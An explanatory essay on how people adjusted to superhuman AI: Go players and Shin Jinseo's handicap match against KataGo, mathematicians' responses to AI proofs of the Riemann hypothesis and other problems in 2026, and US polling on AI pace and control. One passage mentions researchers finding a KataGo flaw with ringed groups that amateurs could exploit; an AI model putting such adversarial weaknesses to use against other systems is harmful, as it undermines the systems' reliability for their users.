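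In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move. Unlike the organizers of over-the-board tournaments, its main international federation allows engines, partly because it could hardly stop people from using them at home. The great majority of top-level games now end in draws. If over-the-board tournaments allowed engines, most of their games would probably be drawn too, and they would lose their audience.

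Chess players now suspect each other of getting help from computers, and human-only contests need some way to catch cheats. In 2019 a grandmaster was caught with a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in France. Major events use metal detectors, and some delay their broadcasts so that an accomplice cannot send a player a computer's moves in time. In 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted to having cheated online when he was younger but denied cheating at the board, and nobody has produced proof that he did.

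When there is no phone to find, analysts can look for cheating by comparing a player's moves with an engine's and asking whether the match is too close for someone of that strength. The 2020 study applied the measure it had used for learning to a real case of cheating in a professional Go match and found that the measure could detect the cheating. But honest players spend years trying to play more like KataGo, and the better they succeed, the more they look like cheats. A sudden improvement is therefore more suspicious than a close match with the engine, although a talented teenager might improve suddenly too. Morse says cheating with AI is "really prevalent" online, where nobody can search a player's room.

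Outside competition, players use engines for almost everything. Morse uses KataGo to test his theories. He guesses that a move will gain half a point, finds that it loses three, and tries to work out why. Previously he would have had to ask much stronger players, and probably travel to Asia to find enough of them. He thinks KataGo became popular with players who study with AI because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, whereas earlier programs gave only a chance of winning.

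He also sees weaker players misusing it. They look at the program's answer before forming a question of their own, and speak too confidently about which move is "right". He thinks they treat Go as an answer sheet, and Lee makes the same complaint about professionals.

Many chess broadcasts, and some Go broadcasts, show a bar with the engine's estimate of who is winning. This is particularly useful in Go, where even good amateurs find it difficult to judge the score. The bar also lets viewers see immediately when a champion has missed the best move, even if they could not have found it themselves.

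### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

At 18, Shin Jinseo lost to a Korean program called HanDol. Aju News quotes him saying in January 2019 that his generation would find it "a little difficult" to win even if they worked hard. He was the world's top player by a wide margin when he played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026.

Shin Jinseo had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two black stones before KataGo's first move. In an even game, Black moves first, and White receives about seven points in compensation. Here KataGo received only half a point, mainly to prevent a draw. Shin therefore began about 18.5 points ahead.

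Two stones is a large lead between equals. The Chinese news site Guancha, relaying a report from the Korean agency Yonhap in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), puts his estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. But that estimate assumes that Black will play as well as the program. Morse says that even with the same two stones, professionals lose about 90% of their casual online games against FineArt, a Chinese program.

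The organizers gave Shin Jinseo other advantages. *Yangcheng Evening News*, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turn. According to Morse, KataGo also played without its handicap mode, in which it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer.

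| Game | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo won | An odd early move by KataGo unsettled Shin Jinseo. He played too cautiously, then too boldly, and lost a fight in the center. |
| July 19 | Shin Jinseo won by 4.5 points | He filled a corner with a long memorized sequence, leaving less room for trouble, and survived a fierce fight later. |
| July 21 | Shin Jinseo won by 11.5 points | He avoided fights and gave up small amounts of territory to keep the position simple. |

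In the second game, Shin Jinseo used his knowledge of KataGo against it by playing a sequence he had studied with the program beforehand and memorized. The sequence is so complicated that someone seeing it for the first time would almost certainly make a mistake. KataGo plays as if its opponent has to work everything out during the game, so it doesn't account for this kind of preparation.

In the third game he lost only seven of his 18.5 points. Morse notes that this seems to imply the player could have kept an even game close, but doesn't really believe it. Morse is probably right, because a player can trade points for safety only when he is far ahead. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap, so someone who read only the headline might conclude that people had caught up.

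*알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026), a *Financial News* column, explains that a textbook publisher and the *Korea Economic Daily* sponsored the match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo to mark ten years since AlphaGo. They surely wanted publicity too. Morse heard that the backers were rich fans of Shin who hoped to repeat the match every year against a stronger setting of KataGo. An even game would have been dull because everyone knew who would win. A two-stone handicap in Shin's favor made the result uncertain, though Guancha reports that most people in the Go world expected him to lose and thought a single win would be a success. Shin received 250 million won, including his appearance fee, and a car.

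A handicap also lets players measure the gap between themselves and a program they cannot beat on even terms. If the best human can win with a two-stone handicap but not without one, players know roughly how large the gap is and can check the next year whether it has changed.

Researchers had earlier found that KataGo misjudged certain ringed groups of stones, a flaw simple enough for amateurs to exploit. Its developers have since trained it on those positions. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo could have looked for another such flaw, but that doing so would have been "lame" because people wanted to see him play real Go.

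### Why the adjustment was easier in games

Spectators pay to watch people, so stronger programs do not compete with human players for this audience. Park Jeong-sang, a Korean commentator, says that games between programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Fans enjoy mistakes, comebacks and a player's character.

People still took up chess in huge numbers long after programs became unbeatable. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are inactive. Much of the growth came from the pandemic, popular streamers and the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so the figures do not show that engines made chess popular.

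More than 200 million people watched Lee play AlphaGo. He wrote in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, but he gave no numbers, and Google, which owns AlphaGo, published the post. In Japan, a national survey of leisure activities put the number of Go players at roughly 6 million in 2010 and 2.5 million in 2015, and it has mostly been 2 million or fewer since. AI cannot have caused most of that fall, which came before AlphaGo beat Lee, but the match did not bring those players back.

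Chess and Go could also adapt more easily because nobody outside the games needs the best move. If Shin Jinseo plays the second-best move, he may lose a prize, but the move affects no one outside the game. Tournaments can therefore exclude stronger programs without harming anyone. A hospital that excluded a more accurate diagnostic program to protect its doctors' dignity would leave its patients with less accurate diagnoses.

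Engines help professional players more than they compete with them. KataGo helps Shin Jinseo train and helps his fans follow the game, but a sponsor cannot replace him with it. Strong players who lived by teaching may have lost pupils to free software, but figures on their incomes are hard to find.

The best players did lose authority. Lee used to inspire fans by showing them new ideas, but after 2016 the new ideas came from programs. Tournament rules could protect his chance of winning a title but couldn't restore that role. Shin Jinseo, who was 15 when Lee lost, seems to mind less. He says that AI keeps him from being arrogant and gives him a reason to keep improving.

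## How mathematicians responded to AI proofs in 2026

Go professionals had years to get used to programs they could not beat, but mathematicians had about six months. In the spring of 2026, many mathematicians could still regard AI as an assistant that made mistakes. By late November, it had proved what many considered the field's greatest open problem. Mathematicians also like to argue in public about what their work is for, so they left an unusually full record of their reactions.

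### From dismissal to the Riemann hypothesis

In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to the review *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Duminil-Copin had won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Early in 2026, another Fields medalist, Martin Hairer, said in the *New York Times* that mathematics was fairly safe, because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea.

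In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the "unit distance conjecture", which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, however dots are arranged on a sheet of paper, the number of pairs exactly one inch apart grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. The model used a difficult technique from algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the result for any journal "without hesitation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

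Soon afterwards, the First Proof project ran a more systematic test. It collected ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, gave them to four AI systems, and asked experts to referee the answers as they would a paper. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist and probably the best-known living mathematician, reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that at least one system produced a publishable or nearly publishable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

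Even so, well-informed people expected a long wait for the hardest problems. On August 12 Joseph Howlett reported in *Scientific American* that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it had made progress on a related problem (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). The same month *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In October Tao guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050 (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026), but his date was off by about 24 years.

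In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. In October the company released solutions to hundreds more open questions at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

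He published about 17 million lines of Lean, enough to fill roughly 250,000 pages. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must be explicit enough for a computer to check. The main danger with such a proof is a trick in the statement, such as a strange definition that makes a hard theorem easy. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without changing a definition or exploiting a fault in the software. Other mathematicians ran the code themselves with several different checking programs.

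The hypothesis has been proved, but mathematicians are still arguing about how much AI proofs are worth, who deserves credit for them, and whether a few companies should control the systems that produce them.

### What young mathematicians said

Dora Woodruff and two other graduate students at MIT set out to survey their own department about how AI was affecting people. The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions answered it, most of them in the United States. The three students published the results on October 29, so the answers predate the Riemann proof. The table combines figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

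| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower than a few months before | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Most respondents used AI anyway. Of those who described their uses, 85% used it to search the literature and 54% to prove particular results. According to DeepTech, about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month of their own money for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind colleagues who had it.

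Some of the written answers describe damage that the percentages don't measure. One research group told a visitor about a problem its members had worked on for months, and they all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete proof made by AI. Other respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work at conferences, and some no longer ended their papers with suggestions for further research, in case somebody gave the suggestions to a model. Advisers told students who came to them with difficulties to ask the AI. One respondent compared the cost of a postdoc, $40,000 a year, with $2,000 of computing for a professor, and expected universities to choose the computing before long.

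People who are upset about AI had more reason to fill in the form, and the three organizers say their sample does not represent the profession. The answers also concern feelings about the future, and although about 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to do so. Still, it is hard to explain such lopsided answers by self-selection alone. The share of young mathematicians who feel less likely to stay could be much lower than the sample's 70% and still be alarming for a field that depends on them.

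Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of mathematicians of all ages. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, asked people about their views, jobs and finances, but warned that it would not be a rigorous survey. An anonymous poll opened in November to anyone who had published a journal article in the last five years. theHigherGeometer (2026), who publicized it on a social network for mathematicians, pointed out that this rule excludes new graduates who have not yet published. After each answer, participants could also see how others had voted, which may have influenced their later answers.

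The published opinions of famous mathematicians are no substitute for broader evidence, as *From Solvers to Research* acknowledges of its own collection. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on more than 20 interviews around the profession's world congress in July, found a good deal of optimism. Several interviewees used AI to search the literature or to find one example within a larger project, and one remarked that people feel less threatened by a search engine than by a system that proves theorems. These interviews took place before September, when systems that prove theorems became much harder to ignore.

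Age and job security probably explain part of the difference. In his blog post *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker writes that he would be thrilled with the new tools if the present moment could last, while students and colleagues without tenure are "freaking out". Postdocs work on short contracts, without the tenure that protects a professor's salary whatever machines can prove.

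Some mathematicians with secure careers also felt grief. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was temporarily leaving the field to work for Google DeepMind. In his prize lecture, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proving theorems, posing conjectures and finding good definitions. According to Plus Magazine, he said that some version of mathematics will be lost, "and it's ok to grieve that".

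### Reasons to welcome the proofs

Kit Yates, a British mathematician and broadcaster, felt shivers down his spine when he read Alpöge's announcement. Hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" had become unconditional on the same day. Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult kind of thinking. But he had mixed feelings about the news, and compared it to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window had disappeared.

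The Lean and Mathlib groups had less cause for unease, because people build such tools so that nobody has to trust a proof's author, human or machine. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years, hurriedly published a 940-page proof of his own. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, doubts that any journal could have refereed it so fast or so thoroughly.

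Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist, called the Riemann proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like physics, where the answer may come first and people then work out why it is true. On this view, the human contribution is taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth asking.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT welcome the end of what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove a theorem first and own the fame. They compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money and is visited by strangers who can make gold from anything. Fighting over gold becomes pointless, and people have to find something else to value. They tell the young that "There is no race with AI to win".

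Mathematicians with permanent jobs can follow that advice more easily. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and Yau was preparing to edit a journal of AI-assisted mathematics. Neither fact makes them wrong, and Etingof says that his views are older than his consulting. In May he had already told students to use AI "to know more mathematics", in his guide *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026).

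### Tao's plan for too many proofs

In a public lecture at the July congress in Philadelphia, Tao gave the most detailed answer to what mathematicians should do next. He asked his audience to suppose that AI could soon do a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost, and then to ask what mathematicians had wanted from research in the first place. He did not try to predict how good AI would become.

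Mathematicians' goals had included solved problems, new theories, trained students and a better understanding of the world. For centuries these went together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, which other people learned and which eventually reached a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore reward the solution and trust that the rest would follow. Terence Tao thinks AI breaks this connection. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If companies aim at solved problems, they may get them without the techniques, the students or the textbooks.

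Tao then tried to state the goal of problem solving and revised it several times. "Solve as many problems as possible" fails because it encourages wrong solutions, so somebody must verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody must explain it. Even a well-explained proof has no effect until other mathematicians have read it, accepted it and begun to use it. The last stage is what he calls canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. He adds that AI's success depended on it, since models learned from the textbooks it produced.

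AI produces proofs faster than people can referee them, and proofs will pile up wherever refereeing still depends on volunteers. Smoother AI writing will not necessarily help readers understand them. Tao recalls being frustrated when young by a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in annotations. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. A model tends to present routine and difficult parts in the same even tone, which makes its proofs hard to learn from even though they are easy to read.

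He concludes that the profession should give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rebuilding. He suggests that mathematicians should publish only results they can explain in a clear, expert-level talk, and that a proof no human can explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He wrote this three months before the Riemann proof, which nobody could explain when it appeared. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leading advocate of Lean, said soon afterwards, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

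People began explaining the proof within days. Colleagues of Alpöge's at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition, then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it still assumes without proof. Tao wants mathematicians to value this sort of work more.

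But AI wrote most of this exposition. Claude drafted Adriazola's account under his direction, and models from three companies wrote Rubinstein's long exposition under Rubinstein's direction. The blog post *Math after AI* (2026) had warned in August that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition, posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Tao expects AI to become much better at exposition, and bases his argument on the later stages, because a community of people can accept a result only as fast as people think. He is probably right about that, but it doesn't follow that the community will need as many paid members as it has now.

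More than half of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting proofs made by machines. Some suspected that the idea appeals mainly to professors with tenure, and asked which foundation would pay thousands of people to explain what a machine had already done. Respondents said they chose mathematics more to understand a field deeply and to create or enjoy beauty than to solve problems. Tao's plan still did not appeal to many of them, apparently because they wanted to reach the understanding themselves while trying to prove something new. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops that is perfectly safe to cross, but said that someone who has never climbed through the valley will not know why the bridge has to stand there.

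### Whether a proof has to give insight

Tao considers the Riemann proof a real proof with work left to do, but Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede don't think it counts as one. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they propose that a proof is something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and conclude that the recent AI proofs meet none of these conditions. A proof is special, they argue, because readers can, at least in principle, go through it themselves instead of taking someone's word for the result. Nobody can go through the Riemann proof's 17 million lines, so readers have to trust a computer.

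For decades, mathematicians described a formal proof, with every step explicit and mechanically checkable, as the ideal that ordinary proofs only approximate. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that it is widely regarded as the "gold standard". In 2026, machines began to meet that standard for major open problems, and some people now want a different one. The timing invites suspicion, as does Harvard's decision to emphasize "character" in admissions after Jewish applicants had begun to do well in its examinations.

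There is good evidence that mathematicians valued understanding long before competition from machines gave them a reason to. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published an incomplete 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that his proof is essentially forgotten too. Mathematicians instead remember the ideas of Évariste Galois, which explained why some equations have such formulas and others do not. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, and many colleagues complained that they had learned nothing from the proof. In 1994 the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we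 do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

However, mathematicians who grumbled about the four-color proof still accepted the theorem, which has been in textbooks ever since. They also accepted the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages that hardly anyone has read in full. When referees could not be completely sure of Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack spheres, he spent years turning it into a formal proof, and its completion in 2014 was widely taken to settle the matter. Formal checking was still seen as a way to resolve doubt in August 2026, when the mathematician Emily Riehl mentioned on Science Friday the argument that people should throw an incomprehensible AI proof "in the garbage" and ask the AI for a formalized one. An AI produced such a formalized proof in November.

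Thurston's essay is hard for either side to use as evidence, because he was trying to persuade a profession that did not behave as he wished. He wrote that explaining and teaching earned no credit. The profession had not changed much 32 years later. The German mathematician Moritz Kassmann said that until the end of August 2026, being first to prove a theorem was still the main criterion for hiring and promotion in academic mathematics.

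*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. It argues that proof became so important because it was the only practical way to check large numbers of intuitions, and perhaps never because it was what made mathematics valuable. If so, universities that hired by counting theorems were using a convenient measure of something harder to see, and machines have made that measure useless. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue.

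On balance, mathematicians have long valued understanding, but they never required it before calling something a proof. It seems reasonable to say that the Riemann proof has so far taught people little and that the field should reward teaching more. Denying that it is a proof seems to add a new requirement. That requirement is still more honest than Harvard's, because its supporters state it openly and can explain why it matters to the work.

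A fairer test of the critics' motives will come when an AI produces a short proof of a famous conjecture, based on an idea that anyone trained in the field can follow and enjoy. That would be a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's definition. If critics still ask for a human author, they will show that insight was not their main concern.

### Refusing to depend on AI companies

Some mathematicians object to the proof regardless of its quality. The Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of Alpöge's announcement. It objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that companies are asking scientists "to entrust their research to machines that AI corporations control". The association argues that these companies use famous problems to publicize the superintelligence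 they want to build. It calls for democratic oversight of AI companies and for mathematical research independent of them.

The statement's weakest claim is that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. Checks the next day left very little room for that doubt, since the theorem's statement is short enough for people to read and several independent programs had verified the rest. The argument about power is stronger. Alpöge used a version of Claude that the public could not buy, so a rival who didn't work at Anthropic had no chance of proving the theorem first by the same method. This objection would still apply if the same model had produced a beautiful ten-page proof.

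The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands and appeared on June 2, is milder. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration, which makes 23 recommendations, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Signatories accept the use of AI but want authors to disclose it, try to credit the people whose ideas the AI drew on, and reserve authorship for humans. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* links the declaration to a wish to show that mathematics flourishes "independently of the imperatives of the commercial AI market". Tao, who supports the declaration, told the congress that mathematicians should set the rules themselves and "not let external actors define those for us" (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

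AI companies went ahead before the rules were settled, and a week after the Navier-Stokes result, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). They warned companies against treating unsolved problems as benchmarks, and more than 7,200 mathematicians signed within days. In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, check AI results and draw up professional standards. Critics calculated that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and noted that much of it would go toward understanding what the companies had produced. The program also supplies researchers with the companies' models, which does little to make them more independent.

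The most complete rejection of AI came from the mathematician Weinreich, who called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and to give papers written without it more weight in promotions. *Math after AI* asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had proved. Forbidding such citations would soon cut its author off from a growing part of mathematics, including everything that rests on the Riemann hypothesis, while allowing them would leave the author indirectly dependent on AI companies.

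Those who refuse to use AI on their own are also at a disadvantage while others keep using it, as the research group betrayed by its visitor discovered. Smaller agreements can work if everyone involved keeps them. *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician's article in Monash Lens, describes one collaboration that excluded AI on ethical grounds and another that embraced it.

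### Rules that exclude AI and rules that test people

Institutions had to act before these arguments were settled. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions and authors' names are public, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

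Hiring committees have a similar problem, because they can no longer learn much about a candidate from a long list of recent theorems. Lance Fortnow (November 2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

| Rule or proposal | Does it exclude AI? | Does it test human understanding? |
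|---|---|---|
| STOC: at most five submissions per author | No | No, it saves reviewers' time |
| STOC: public submissions and names | No | No, but it puts reputations at risk |
| STOC: a video by an author | No | Yes |
| Hiring advice: at most three recent works, with questions | No | Yes |
| Tao: publish only what an author can explain in an expert talk | No | Yes |
| Leiden Declaration: only humans get credit | Only from authorship | No |
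| Weinreich: posts for people who avoid AI | Yes | No |

Institutions that have adopted rules let people use AI freely but ask them to show that they understand the result. Mathematicians could not easily ban programs, as chess and Go tournaments do, because a theorem proved with a computer's help is just as true and useful as one proved without it.

It is too early to say how well the tests work. A video is a weak test, since an author can read out a script that a model wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt with questions. A committee that questions a candidate at a blackboard for an hour will learn much more, but only a department with a short list of candidates has time to do this. Despite the cap at STOC, the public list for its 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

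The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided how the rules for its million-dollar prizes apply to AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that "We haven't decided". On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that it would still be a struggle to reach "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It added that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. The institute therefore appears to be open to AI proofs but to require that people understand them, so a machine check of correctness would not be enough.

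The Clay Mathematics Institute would still have to choose whom to pay. Its rules let it recognize earlier work on which a solution crucially depends and share the prize with the people who did that work. After the Navier-Stokes result, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the institute giving the whole award to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research program had led to the solution, reasoning that it cannot give a prize to an AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list of people with a similar claim could go back more than a century.

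## Where the public and elites stand on superhuman AI

Mathematicians could examine the proofs they were arguing about, but people who answer polls on superhuman AI usually have only the pollster's description of it and may never have considered the subject before. Politicians read the results anyway, and many such polls had been published by the end of 2026.

### What Americans think of the pace

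Several pollsters have asked American adults whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. In February, roughly two-thirds said it was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked in early summer. In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that most thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026).

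| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share answering "too fast" was almost the same in all three surveys, although AI improved a great deal between February and September. Different pollsters ran the surveys, which could hide a small change. The larger share answering "too slow" in September may not mean much, because 16% in Pew's survey said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers.

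Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say in September that AI was moving too fast (76% against 54%), but the parties agreed about human control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

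Some people who expect AI to go well share these worries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adult citizens interviewed in February and March. Of these, 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years and 42% expected it to be bad, but 57% expected it to help medical research. Overall, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

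On September 30, after several public warnings about AI agents acting on their own, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm themselves. Most wanted companies either to slow down (47%) or to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

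### Polls on AI that is smarter than people

People asked about "AI" in a poll could be thinking of a chatbot or a self-driving car. Fewer polls ask about systems that would outperform people at nearly everything, and advocacy groups paid for most of those that do.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025 and published the main results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey asked the same people about two levels of ability. "Expert-level AI" would match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

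For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% said that developers should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never, and 64% gave one of those two answers. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible. The benefits of superhuman AI also appealed to fewer people: 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, while 67% considered solving all major scientific challenges, the most popular reason for superhuman AI, a good reason to build it.

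This is some of the best evidence that greater ability by itself makes people more opposed, because the same respondents judged both systems. But the descriptions differed in more than ability. According to the full slides, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. A fair summary of the debate might well include these points, but some of the 13-point rise in "never" could be a response to the change from "significant" to "extreme".

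A year later, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This doesn't necessarily mean opposition had fallen from 64%, because the two surveys gave different answer choices to different groups of people.

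### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, tested how much its own results depended on the question, which is unusual for an advocate. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited through opt-in online panels and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. The least popular version, testing the most capable models for national-security risks, had 59% support. The most popular, with 78%, was mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

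Support for oversight varied by 19 points, from a comfortable majority to an overwhelming one. Support for bans varied much more.

| Proposal | What voters could choose instead | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until proven safe | no regulation | 63% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until proven safe | mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban local data centers | data centers with no AI rules | 57% |
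| Ban local data centers | data centers with AI guardrails | 38% |
| Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | nothing, voters agreed or disagreed | 82% |

An advocate of a ban could truthfully quote the first figure or the last, and an opponent could quote the second. The second and fifth proposals are nearly the same policy, since both would hold back more powerful systems until somebody shows they are safe, but one drew 21% support and the other 82%. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. The standards that beat the ban also included safeguards to stop AI from escaping human control, so a voter could prefer them to a ban without caring less about control.

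In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who work on AI supported heavy regulation more than any other approach, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have raised support for the first option, since few people will say they are against being careful.

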